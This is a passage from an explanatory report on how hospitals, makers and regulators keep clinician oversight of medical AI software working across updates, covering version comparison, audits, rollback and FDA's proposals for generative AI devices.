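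Green would replace these rules with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then obtain public approval.

Medicine already meets part of Green's demand for evidence that human oversight works. Regulators often ask makers of image-reading software to test it with radiologists, and the MASAI trial showed that radiologists working with one product found more cancers. Green's evidence comes largely from judges, police officers and volunteers in experiments, and doctors may supervise software better than they do. But the medical evidence is about particular versions of the software, and Green's test would require new evidence whenever an update could plausibly change how well clinicians catch errors. That would delay some useful updates, so the requirement makes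 more sense when a model is replaced than when it is slightly recalibrated. Green's criticism applies best where a hospital or maker argues that an update needs no further testing because clinicians sign off on the results.

### A human decision, whatever the accuracy

Some people would keep a human decision-maker even if software alone made fewer mistakes. Crootof and colleagues describe a strong and a weak form of this view. In the strong form, letting software make an important decision about a person reduces that person to data, and a human decision shows respect simply because a human makes it. In the weak form, the human matters because of what they do, such as listening to the patient, considering unusual circumstances and giving reasons the patient can challenge.

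The strong form still holds after any update, because the clinician is human whichever version is running. But a clinician who approves everything without reading it also meets it, and that shows the patient little respect. The weak form requires more, and an update can make it harder to meet. Suppose a patient's scan looks the same as last year's, but the software has changed its answer from benign to suspicious. A doctor who doesn't know about the update can't tell the patient whether the body or the program has changed, so any reason the doctor gives may be a guess.

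The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse diagnosis by AI, based on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that a few companies will come to control diagnosis. Hatherley replies that this principle is too broad because it would let patients refuse any medical practice about which they had a rational concern. Hatherley also rejects a general duty to tell patients that a clinician is using AI, arguing that if software is too unreliable to use safely, disclosure only shifts responsibility away from the hospitals, regulators and developers who should have fixed or withdrawn it.

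Hatherley makes this argument only about locked systems, and even for those, an update may create a narrower duty to inform patients. Berz argues that if a tool is known to work less well for a certain group, a patient in that group may be entitled to know about the added risk before agreeing to its use. A lack of test results for the group would not be enough to create this entitlement. An update that made the software worse for some patients could therefore change what doctors have to tell them, but doctors would first need to be told about the risk.

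### Is a learning system a research project?

A clinician's sign-off doesn't mean the patient has consented, which may matter if the software learns from that patient. Hatherley notes that continuous updating may blur the boundary between research and practice. He and colleagues, including the philosopher Robert Sparrow, have argued that using an adaptive system should usually count as medical research.

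One argument for treating an adaptive system's learning as research starts from the purpose of that learning. Treatment aims to help the patient, whereas research aims to produce knowledge that applies to others. A patient diagnosed by an adaptive system would normally get the same benefit from a locked one, so the extra learning serves future patients. It also resembles the model's original training, which proponents of this argument already regard as research. The maker gains from every additional patient and has a reason to encourage use of the system where it isn't needed. The main exception is a device that learns only about its own user, such as an implant that predicts one person's epileptic seizures.

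If Sparrow, Hatherley and their colleagues are right, an ethics committee would have to review the use of systems that keep learning, and patients would usually have to consent, although a committee could waive consent when the risk was low. Hospitals might prefer to classify the learning as quality improvement, which generally needs less review. Sparrow, Hatherley and their colleagues reply that quality improvement aims to improve care in one place, while what a shared model learns also affects patients elsewhere. They add that learning can make a model worse, and that some patients may supply data for an update that serves people like them less well.

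Treating adaptive machine learning as research, an idea discussed in the published reply *Adaptive Machine Learning as Research: Does the Cure Fit the Disease?* (2024), would solve only part of the oversight problem. Ethics review could force a maker to state the risks of an update and watch for harm, but a patient's consent wouldn't help a radiologist find the new version's mistakes. The case for this approach is also weaker for the locked models that make up today's market. Retraining one on patients' records may be research, but using the finished version to diagnose somebody is ordinary care.

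### Autonomy with audit

The break-even condition is the basis of the best argument for autonomous software. If clinicians add more errors than they remove, and the added and removed errors are about equally harmful, patients would do better with software acting alone and people auditing a sample of its results. Crootof and colleagues cite a proposal by the law professor Orly Lobel to ban human intervention where it would reduce the benefits of automation and add error or bias. They also cite a prediction by Michael Froomkin and colleagues that negligence law could have a similar effect without a ban. Once following the software became the standard of care, doctors would risk being sued for departing from it, and their part in the decision would shrink.

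This argument depends on knowing the error rate of the version in use, and an audit may be slow to detect a change. Suppose software produces 1,000 results a month, 4% of them wrong, and auditors check a random 10%. They would expect to find four errors, or eight if an update doubled the error rate. An alarm set at eight errors would go off by chance about one month in 20 if the rate had not changed, and would miss the doubling nearly half the time in any one month. Meanwhile, about 80 wrong results a month would go out without review. Utah's prescribing pilots, which reduce physician review after a set number of cases, have the same problem if the model changes.

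Requiring a clinician to sign every result doesn't necessarily make patients safer. If the software gets 80 of 1,000 results wrong, a clinician who catches 20% of the errors and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct results would stop 16 errors but add about 28. Whether sign-off is safer depends on the software's error rate, the clinician's two rates and the harm each kind of error does. An update can change all of these, so a decision to require or drop sign-off needs to be based on evidence about the version now in use.

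## How can hospitals and makers renew oversight after an update?

A hospital can renew oversight by running the old and new versions on the same local cases, finding where their answers differ, and preparing clinicians for the differences. To do this, it needs notice of the update from the maker and access to both versions. It is much harder to confirm after release that the new version doesn't miss more disease than the old one, because that can take hundreds of patients with the disease.

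### The maker's notice and a local comparison

The retrained version of the invented nodule software found about as many nodules as before and made fewer false marks, but it made mistakes on different X-rays. Suppose a hospital hears that the maker will release this version in six weeks.

The American College of Radiology, the main professional body for US radiologists, wrote the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The text put to the college's council recommends that makers notify customers before deploying a new version, and encourages them to supply change notes that flag any shift in performance for particular groups of patients. It also says hospitals should keep an inventory that lists each product's version, installation date, local test results and user training.

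Update notices and records cost little, but they fail if a supplier replaces a model on its own servers without warning, or if the notice reaches a purchasing manager who doesn't pass it on. A hospital can reduce the first risk with a contract that requires notice and lets the hospital delay updates.

Next, the hospital's imaging IT staff run both versions on archived X-rays, outside the system used for care. The college recommends using images of varying quality from a range of machines and agreeing in advance what performance is acceptable. It wrote this advice for a product's initial evaluation and doesn't expressly recommend repeating the test for each version, but the same reasons for testing apply.

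Suppose the archive supplies 200 X-rays with a confirmed nodule and 800 without. If the local results match the maker's, the new version will find 8 nodules that the old one missed and miss 7 that the old one found. It will also remove 72 false marks and add 40. The versions will disagree on 127 of the 1,000 X-rays. If two radiologists each spend three minutes on every disagreement, they will need about 13 hours combined, compared with 100 hours for the whole set.

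The radiologists look for patterns they can describe to colleagues. They might find that 30 of the 40 new false marks are on healed rib fractures, and that 5 of the 7 newly missed nodules are behind the heart. Five nodules are too few to establish a weakness, so the hospital should run more X-rays with nodules behind the heart through both versions.

A test built from archived images leaves out nodules that everyone overlooked, because a nodule counts as confirmed only if somebody found it. Images from a scanner that the hospital has since replaced may also not represent current ones.

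### Retraining the model to keep its old successes

If the comparison shows too many new mistakes, the hospital can ask the maker for a more compatible version. Hospitals usually can't retrain the model themselves because they don't control it. Bansal and colleagues' method gives extra weight in training to the cases that the old version got right. The maker trains several candidates with different weights, measures each one's accuracy and compatibility, and chooses among them.

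Making an update more compatible with the old version reduces its accuracy, especially at high levels of compatibility. The invented figures below show how a maker might weigh this tradeoff for 1,000 cases. In this example, clinicians catch 60% of the mistakes they know from the old version but at first only 20% of new ones, and they never override a correct answer.

| Version | Correct answers | New mistakes | Old mistakes that remain | Mistakes left after review, at first | Mistakes left once clinicians know the version |
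|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 900 | – | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Ordinary retraining | 950 | 30 | 20 | 32 | 20 |
| Some extra weight on old successes | 945 | 15 | 40 | 28 | 22 |
| Heavy extra weight | 920 | 3 | 77 | 33 | 32 |

In this example, retraining with some extra weight on compatibility gives the best results at first, but ordinary retraining does better once clinicians catch 60% of all mistakes. Compatibility is therefore most useful when clinicians learn slowly or the maker releases updates often. Heavy weighting avoids a few unfamiliar mistakes but loses most of the improvement.

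The method also assumes that the old version's successes are still worth preserving. If the hospital has changed its scanners, success on older images may not carry over to images from the new scanners. A version that is compatible across the maker's test data may still make new errors on the cases that matter most at one hospital.

### Shadow testing on live cases

The hospital can next run the new version as a shadow test on live cases, while clinicians still see only the old version's output. This can reveal problems that tests on archived cases miss, such as a faulty data connection or an unsuitable threshold like the one Google's team found in London. The hospital pays for extra computing and staff time, and patients wait longer for any benefit from the update.

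A shadow test can't show whether radiologists would catch the new version's mistakes, because they never see its marks. It may also favour the old version, because radiologists write their reports with that version's marks in front of them and may copy some of its mistakes. If the hospital then treats the reports as the truth, it will count those mistakes as correct. To avoid this, experts should review the disagreements without knowing which version gave which answer.

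### Deciding which changes clinicians need to know about

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a way to decide when to tell users about an update. The maker first checks whether the original regulatory assessment allowed for the change. If it didn't, the change leads to a new assessment, a return to the old version or some other escalation.

Second, the maker draws up a profile of measurable properties that show whether the system is working correctly, which might include accuracy, resistance to dataset shift, security and the effectiveness of human oversight. The measurements place the system on one of a few discrete levels. In Ferrario and Hatherley's simplest example, the only property is accuracy, and the boundaries between three levels are at 68% and 90%. A fall from 95% to 92% leaves the system on the top level, while a fall to 89% moves it down a level and requires a response. They argue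 that discrete levels prevent small fluctuations from causing repeated reassessments, although a system whose accuracy hovered around 90% could still be reassessed repeatedly.

The third step covers updates that leave the system on the same level. The maker measures how much the profile has changed since the system was first deployed, for instance by adding up the changes in each property. If the overall change exceeds a set threshold, the maker tells users.

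Whether the maker has to report an update depends heavily on which properties the profile includes. In the maker's tests of the nodule software, sensitivity rose from 88% to 88.5% and specificity from 80% to 84%. If those are the only two properties, the profile has changed by a total of 4.5 percentage points. With a threshold of 5 points, the maker wouldn't have to tell anyone, even though the two versions disagreed on 355 of 3,000 X-rays. The change would be easier to detect if the profile also included the rate of disagreement or the sensitivity for nodules in each part of the lung.

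Using the first deployed version as the baseline for every update detects gradual change, but clinicians base their expectations mostly on the version they used last. In Ferrario and Hatherley's illustration, the third, fourth and fifth updates all cross the threshold because they are all far from the first version. Resetting the baseline after each disclosure would match clinicians' experience better and produce fewer unnecessary notices.

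Ferrario and Hatherley say that no single method can determine the right measures and thresholds, so makers and hospitals would have to justify them case by case. The profile would be part of the maker's regulatory file, and the maker would be responsible for any decision not to disclose an update below the threshold. Makers have a commercial reason to set the threshold high, since frequent warnings could worry customers. Hospitals should therefore have a say in the threshold, and they can apply a stricter one to their own comparisons.

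Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that their imagined stroke software display a short banner with the date of the update and a warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed. A click would open a summary, and auditors would have a fuller record. The hospital would also acknowledge receiving the information.

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the need for such a record with a junior doctor who, four days after an update, wrongly keeps a patient under observation instead of arranging a transfer. The maker can show that the software stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained staff when it installed the product, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. A record of the notice would show that, but it wouldn't prove that the doctor had understood the notice or would check the software any better. Ferrario and Hatherley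 have not tested their proposal, and they leave choosing thresholds and experimenting with different notices to future work.

### Retraining the readers

A notice may not be enough to change clinicians' habits. After every new version or change in intended use, the American College of Radiology's text calls for supplementary training that covers common pitfalls and lessons from monitoring, but it doesn't require evidence that the training has worked.

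A hospital could test whether its radiologists still catch the software's mistakes after an update by giving them 40 X-rays marked by the new version, including 10 on which the software is wrong. If the group used to correct 7 of 10 mistakes by the old version and now corrects only 4, it needs more practice or a different workflow, such as recording an opinion before the marks appear. If 20 radiologists need an hour each, the exercise would take 20 hours of staff time per update, or 240 hours a year with monthly updates.

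Ten mistakes are too few to judge any one radiologist, and people who know they are being tested may look harder than usual. Another option is to release the new version to a few radiologists first and review their cases closely. That gives more realistic evidence but exposes some patients to mistakes the radiologists haven't yet learned to recognise.

### How many cases does an audit need?

Suppose a hospital knows that the old version detected 90% of patients with a disease, and it wants to notice if the new one detects only 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (a one-sided 5% test) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80% power). The number of patients with the disease that it needs is:

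n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 253

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 80% targets. If 1% of the people examined have the disease, the hospital needs about 25,300 examinations. The table shows how long this would take at a hospital that performs 10,000 examinations a year.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Patients with the disease | Examinations at 1% prevalence | Time needed |
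|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 6,900 | 8 months |
| 85% | 253 | 25,300 | 2.5 years |
| 88% | 1,471 | 147,100 | 15 years |

Even these numbers are too low if the hospital doesn't know the old version's sensitivity exactly. If it has to estimate both sensitivities from separate groups of patients, it needs about 540 patients with the disease for each version to detect a fall from 90% to 85%. Running both versions on the same patients takes fewer. If 8% of patients with the disease are detected only by the old version and 3% only by the new one, about 270 are enough. They can come from an archive, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for new cases.

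False alarms are easier to monitor. To detect a fall in specificity from 90% to 85%, the hospital needs results from 253 people without the disease, which takes about nine days of examinations. It would therefore soon notice if an update made the software flag too many people, but it might take years to notice that the software was missing more disease.

Monthly updates make the problem worse because this hospital would see only about eight patients with the disease before the next version arrived. Testing each version for a fall in sensitivity to 85% would take more than 300,000 examinations a year. Even if sensitivity never changed, 12 separate tests would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

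A small hospital can ask the maker to release updates less often, or pool results with other hospitals that use the same version. Thirty hospitals of this size would together see about 250 patients with the disease a month. Pooling could hide a fault that affects only one hospital or one type of scanner, so each hospital would still need a local comparison.

### When clinicians' actions distort the results

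Monitoring can mislead when clinicians act on the software's output and change the outcome. Suppose an alarm monitors 1,000 hospital patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. It flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. If nobody acted on the alarm, its sensitivity would be 80%, and 47% of flagged patients would deteriorate.

Now suppose doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of those 80 deteriorations. Then 40 flagged patients deteriorate, along with the 20 the alarm missed. The alarm's apparent sensitivity falls to 67% (40 out of 60), and only 24% of the flagged patients deteriorate. The alarm appears less accurate because doctors used it successfully. If the maker retrains the model on these records without accounting for the treatment, the new version may rate such patients as low risk.

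With image readers, the distortion can hide a decline. Suppose 100 X-rays each show a nodule. The old version marks 90 of them, and radiologists catch 5 of the 10 it misses. They report 95 nodules, so the software's apparent sensitivity is 95% (90 of 95). The new version marks only 85, and radiologists, who don't know its weaknesses yet, catch 5 of the 15 it misses. They report 90 nodules, so the apparent sensitivity is 94% (85 of 90). This monitoring figure has barely changed, even though the software's true sensitivity has fallen by five points and the radiologists' catch rate has fallen from 50% to 33%.

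Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology, compares AI results with radiology reports from participating hospitals. The College says the registry has to infer a "surrogate ground truth" from each report, using language models to extract the findings. Agreement between the software and the report may therefore mean that both are right, or that the radiologist followed the software's mistake. Disagreements are still useful because the hospital can review those cases.

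A hospital can reduce the distortion by having radiologists read a random sample of images without the software's marks, or by waiting for biopsies and later diagnoses. The extra readings take radiologists' time, and later diagnoses can take years. Follow-up can also be uneven, because patients the software flags are more likely to have further tests than those it clears.

### Returning to the old version

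Before an update, a hospital needs to decide who may switch the software off and what would justify it. The American College of Radiology's text recommends setting criteria for returning to an earlier version and training staff to work without the software during an outage.

*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a rollback for software that prioritises images from a single scanner. A monitoring system measures how far the software's outputs have moved from a baseline set at deployment. The software is updated in week 6, and an alert follows in week 7. In week 8, the team investigates, carries out a limited rollback and pauses the software to fix errors in image preparation. The team retests the software before putting it back into use, and the measure returns to normal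 in week 10.

This kind of monitoring can detect changes in outputs within days because it doesn't need the patients' true diagnoses. But a change isn't necessarily for the worse, and a deliberate update should change some outputs. A hospital that keeps the old baseline may get an alert about a useful improvement. It could instead use its shadow test results as the new baseline.

Rolling back an update won't work if the maker has withdrawn the old version, or if that version can't handle the scanner that made the update necessary. The hospital may then have to work without the software, which is harder if its clinicians are out of practice. Clinicians also need to know about a rollback, because those who have adapted to the new version will expect the wrong things from the old one.

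### What hospitals and regulators do now

In the United States, professional bodies have begun turning parts of this process into voluntary programmes. The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) reports that the college's council approved the parameter in 2026. The college's recognition programme, ARCH-AI, guides hospitals to list their software versions, test products locally before deployment and define rules for stopping them. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities have joined. The college expects its council to approve a formal accreditation programme in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

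Assess-AI lets hospitals compare their results with national figures and tracks software versions, imaging equipment and protocols, according to Healthcare IT News' *American College of Radiology launches AI quality registry*. Recording the version makes it possible to pool cases from hospitals with the same update, which could ease the shortage of cases at small hospitals.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It recommends that hospitals arrange for suppliers to tell them about updates that might need an unplanned performance check, and that hospitals treat a major decline in performance after an update like other patient safety events. In May 2026, the coalition followed this with playbooks on eight areas of governance, including training and the management of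 outside suppliers. It describes the playbooks as a framework for certification (Coalition for Health AI, 2026).

The Joint Commission launched that voluntary certification in June 2026. Its officials told Healthcare Dive that hospitals need a register of their AI products and a way to track changes to them. The commission left the details open so that small and rural hospitals could take part. A certificate therefore doesn't guarantee any particular test after an update.

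Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first organisation to earn the certificate, according to *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (Digital Health Insights, August 2026). The assessor picked an AI tool from the inventory, examined the supplier's contract and the hospital's evaluation data, and asked staff how they used the tool. An assessor could check an update the same way, by asking clinicians what had changed and comparing their answers with the hospital's records.

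On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reported that the FDA also asked what should trigger a response and how people interact with the software. The request itself gave makers and hospitals no new duties.

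US hospitals may lose the disclosures about AI tools that developers of certified health-record systems must now make. The federal office for health IT (ASTP/ONC) proposed removing this requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, which was still pending in August 2026. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office cites the White House's policy of deregulating AI as one reason. Hospitals could still negotiate contracts that require developers to tell them about updates, but this is likely to be harder for small hospitals than for large health systems.

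Membership of these programmes doesn't show how many hospitals test each new version. Healthcare Dive notes that many providers say they don't know their organisation's AI policies, so a hospital may have a procedure for updates that its clinicians don't know about. Developers have often neglected updates too. Otokiti and colleagues found that only 9% of 390 studies of clinical AI models published between March 2020 and December 2021 mentioned plans or methods for updating them. Almost all of those models were still in research, so the figure doesn't show how makers handle products now in use.

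## What changes when the product is built on a general-purpose model?

A maker that builds a diagnostic product on another company's general-purpose model does not control every update. The supplier can change or withdraw the model, possibly for reasons unrelated to medicine. Such products are also harder to test, because users can type almost anything into them and the same input may produce different answers. On 18 August 2026, FDA asked for public comment on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper has no legal force, so the ordinary device rules still apply.

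Generative AI produces new text, images or other content instead of choosing from a fixed set of outputs. Many generative AI products are built on general-purpose models, which FDA calls foundation models.

### One version, several answers

The maker of the invented nodule software could compare two versions by running each once on the same 3,000 X-rays. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's account of the discussion paper, explains that this is harder with generative AI because the inputs are open-ended, one product may perform several subtasks, and similar prompts can produce different outputs.

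A language model can give different answers to the same input even when its weights stay fixed, as in a locked model. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and most products then choose among the likely ones partly at random.

This variation can make a harmless update look harmful. Suppose a product has a 90% chance of naming the right diagnosis each time it runs on any of 1,000 test cases, and a hospital runs the old and new versions once each. Even if the two versions are identical, about 90 cases will be right only in the first run and another 90 only in the second, so the measured backward compatibility will be about 90%.

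To allow for chance, the hospital can run each case several times with each version. If the old version gets a case right in 10 runs out of 10 and the new one in 4 out of 10, the update has probably made that case worse. But running 1,000 cases 10 times with each version produces 20,000 answers. At 30 seconds each, grading them would take a clinician about 167 hours.

Another language model could do some of the grading. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), FDA says in its discussion paper that its expectations of independence would also apply to a language model acting as the expert judge. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, has long argued for this kind of grading.

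Doctors face the same uncertainty with far fewer cases. When they get an unfamiliar answer, the cause may be an update, a difference between patients, the wording of the question or chance. A doctor who tries a known difficult case on a new version and gets the right answer may conclude that the update fixed the problem, even though another run would have repeated the old mistake.

### Conversations that start to direct the doctor

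A clinician's role can also shift during a single conversation. A doctor might begin by asking what can cause chest pain, add details about the patient over several turns, and eventually receive an instruction to order a particular scan. FDA regards this shift as a matter of degree. Hall Render explains that an output can become more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the output less directive.

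A product built on a general-purpose model could leave the doctor a real choice in its first answer but very little in its tenth. This matters because the US exemption for decision support software depends on the professional being able to review the basis of a recommendation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA's new paper uses similar ideas about independent review but leaves its policy on exempt software unchanged. A new model might give instructions earlier in a conversation than the old one did, and a maker that tested only single questions would miss the change.

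Software that only writes summaries can be difficult to check for a different reason. The Norwegian Directorate of Health gives the example of a tool that summarises a consultation and inserts a diagnosis nobody discussed. The doctor who was in the room could spot the mistake, but a colleague who reads the summary a week later probably couldn't.

### When the supplier changes or retires the model

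A maker usually controls parts of its product such as the standing instructions to the model, the documents the software retrieves for it, and the guardrails that block certain outputs, but the supplier controls the model itself. According to Hall Render, the model may also influence when the product refuses to answer and how it formats its output. If a new version refused more questions about drug doses, doctors could lose advice they were used to getting, even if none of the software's answers were false.

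Suppose a company sells an FDA-cleared tool that suggests urgent diagnoses in emergency departments. The supplier of the tool's underlying model announces that it will retire the model in four months. The company must choose another model, rewrite the instructions tailored to the old one, and repeat its tests. Unless an authorised change control plan covers the replacement, the company will probably also need a new FDA review. Hospitals will lose the tool if the company can't finish this work before the supplier retires the old model.

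Innolitics advises makers to negotiate notice of changes and version pinning, where the supplier keeps providing one fixed version. Pinning keeps the maker's test results relevant and lets clinicians keep using what they have learned about the model's weaknesses. Even with pinning, answers can vary between runs, the maker can change its own instructions or documents, and the supplier may change filters outside the model unless the contract covers them. A pinned model can also suffer from dataset shift, its medical knowledge gets older, and the supplier will eventually stop supporting it.

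A maker that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep it for longer, but must maintain and secure it and decide when newer models are enough of an improvement to justify switching.

A manufacturer that uses another company's model may not know when the supplier has changed it. In 2024 Innolitics asked FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect an unannounced change by a cloud supplier. Suppose the test has 200 cases and the product has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If the alarm is set so that an unchanged product triggers it on 5% of nights, it would give about 18 false alarms a year. It would detect a fall to 85% on nearly three nights in four, but a fall to 89% on only about one night in eight. Averaging 30 nightly scores, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm, would detect the smaller fall about four times in five, but would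 take a month.

Even a steady score can hide new mistakes, so the maker should also compare the results case by case.

The trials of physicians using language models didn't compare successive versions of one model. A trial that did would need the same clinical cases for each version, repeated runs, and clinicians who used both versions.

### Giving the model a smaller job

Makers can limit the effect of a model change by limiting what the model decides. UpDoc's software, for example, follows up with patients between medical visits. According to Innolitics, FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281) as a narrow language-model function that a clinician supervises. Innolitics describes a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, which always gives the same result for the same inputs, so the maker can test the protocol much like conventional software.

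In a product with this design, replacing the language model would leave the protocol unchanged but could alter the data that goes into it. If the patient reports a reading of 140 and the model records 114, the protocol may give the wrong advice even though it is working as designed. A supervising clinician who looked only at the recorded number and the advice would see nothing wrong, and would have to check the number against the conversation to catch the mistake.

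UpDoc's clearance seems to conflict with FDA's public position. Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was "generative AI-enabled". In a separate report, MedTech Dive wrote more cautiously that most authorised AI devices don't include generative AI.

Both the spokesperson and Innolitics could be right if FDA counts a device as generative only when a generative model produces its medical output. This reading fits Innolitics' description of UpDoc, but it is an inference. A hospital therefore shouldn't take the spokesperson's statement to mean that none of its authorised devices contains a language model.

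Companies are developing products that give the model a larger diagnostic role. MedTech Dive reports that FDA has granted breakthrough designation to tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary for interpreting chest X-rays and drafting radiology reports. The designation can speed up development and review but doesn't allow a company to sell the product.

### Where does supervision fit in FDA's framework?

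FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance, and proposes no policy. FDA also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to adopt the ideas in the paper. The paper contains 26 questions, and FDA accepted comments on them until 19 October 2026. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take several months or years.

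FDA suggests judging risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. As Lenz explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), it has four steps:

1. giving information that doesn't direct action, such as a score for cardiovascular risk;
2. directing someone to act, for example by telling a patient to seek emergency care;
3. taking action under a health professional's supervision;
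4. acting fully autonomously.

The second axis is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. According to Innolitics, FDA places advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy near the low end. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

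Software that acts under supervision is therefore less risky than software that acts alone. Lenz compares the framework to the usual method of assessing device risk. In this comparison, the first axis roughly corresponds to the probability of harm, which rises as oversight decreases, and the second to the severity of harm.

But the first axis describes how a product is supposed to be used and doesn't measure how well anyone supervises it. Catch rates vary so widely that two products could both be on the third step and give patients very different protection. An update could also reduce the catch rate without moving the product along either axis. To detect that, FDA would have to ask for evidence of how well clinicians perform with the updated version.

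FDA asks whether the user's expertise should affect the assessment. A generalist may be less able than a specialist to recognise a wrong answer, and patients may be less able still. Hall Render adds that even a professional may be unable to judge the output of software that processes signals or runs laboratory tests. Covington notes that FDA hasn't said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to existing medical device classes.

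### Testing a product as if it were a doctor

FDA's proposed method borrows from how doctors qualify. A maker can't test every question someone might put to a language model, just as nobody tests a doctor on every patient they might meet. FDA would instead have the maker test a range of abilities and then confirm the results under clinical conditions. Good results for the underlying model alone wouldn't be enough, so the maker would test the finished product, including its instructions and guardrails.

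Innolitics lists ten elements of this competency assessment, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Elements | Examples of what a test would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3 | Missed emergencies, unnecessary referrals, false confidence, conversations that drift outside the product's scope |
| Clinical proficiency | 4 | Outdated knowledge, settling on a diagnosis too early, dosing errors, wording that encourages automation bias |
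| Generalisability | 2 | Different answers in repeated runs or to reworded questions, weaker performance for some groups of patients |
| Agentic ability, for software that carries out tasks in several steps | 1 | Failure to notice a tool's error or to stop for human approval before an irreversible step |

A laboratory test can show whether a product signals uncertainty when it should, but not whether a busy doctor notices the warning. The second stage, clinical confirmation, could test this. FDA's options range from running the product on past patients' data, through shadow testing, trained actors playing patients, and clinicians' assessment of real cases, to a prospective study. To measure the catch rate, a maker would need a study in which clinicians use the product, but FDA says it might not always require a prospective study.

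Lenz questions whether the new terms add much, since makers already have to verify and validate devices. A more serious objection is that FDA doesn't discuss how a maker should specify what a generative device must do. Without that specification, makers will find it hard to choose an acceptance threshold for a new version. A maker of nodule software can require a certain sensitivity, but a product that discusses any symptom needs a much longer set of requirements.

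### Retesting after a change

The first competency assessment could serve as the baseline for later versions. After a change to the model, instructions, retrieved documents or guardrails, the maker would retest the same abilities, which FDA calls re-benchmarking. FDA is considering several levels of control, from a record in the maker's quality system to FDA permission before release. A change control plan could cover some updates, but Hall Render notes that changes to generative products may be hard to specify in advance.

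If a test's questions are public, a supplier that trains new models on text from the internet may include them in the training data, which FDA calls data contamination. A new model may then do better on the repeated test than on real patients. A maker should therefore keep some test cases private and replace them from time to time, while also rerunning the original ones for comparison.

Between updates, independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations, but for a broad product even a large sample might include few conversations about each condition. If reviewers read 1,000 conversations a month, spread evenly over 200 conditions, they would see only five for each. The product could get much worse at recognising one condition before reviewers could detect the change. Reviewers would also need to know what the treating doctor did with the product's answer, because otherwise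 they could not tell which of its mistakes the doctor caught.

FDA asks whether stronger monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale. Innolitics supports this trade-off, arguing that a study before approval tests one version on one population, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. It adds that the cost of studies before approval can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Innolitics sells services to these companies, but its point about versions is sound, because a large study of a model that the supplier soon replaces may tell doctors little about the product they now use.

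The exchange makes the most sense for low-risk products whose failures show up quickly, and the least for products that might miss a rare cancer. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested a similar exchange before but has been reluctant to adopt it.

### What the supplier has to disclose

A device maker may know little about how its supplier trained and tested the model. FDA suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, in which the supplier would give FDA confidential information. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could refer FDA to that file in its own submission. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to FDA's arrangement for drugs, under which a gel capsule manufacturer can keep the capsule's ingredients secret from the drug company that uses it.

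The file could describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, and its results for different patient groups. It could also contain the supplier's commitments to give notice of updates. Filing it wouldn't authorise the model for medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

Confidentiality would make suppliers more willing to take part, but it would make the file less useful for oversight. If a supplier told FDA that its new model often misses appendicitis in older patients, the device maker might not see that information, and a doctor wouldn't unless somebody put it in the product's labelling. FDA would therefore need a way to make sure that relevant warnings reach clinicians. Innolitics notes that FDA asks how to make the scheme useful when suppliers have little incentive to disclose.

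FDA also asks how makers should detect and respond to changes in a supplier's model. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. The law firm Katten points out that monitoring may need to cover the underlying model as well as the maker's own model.

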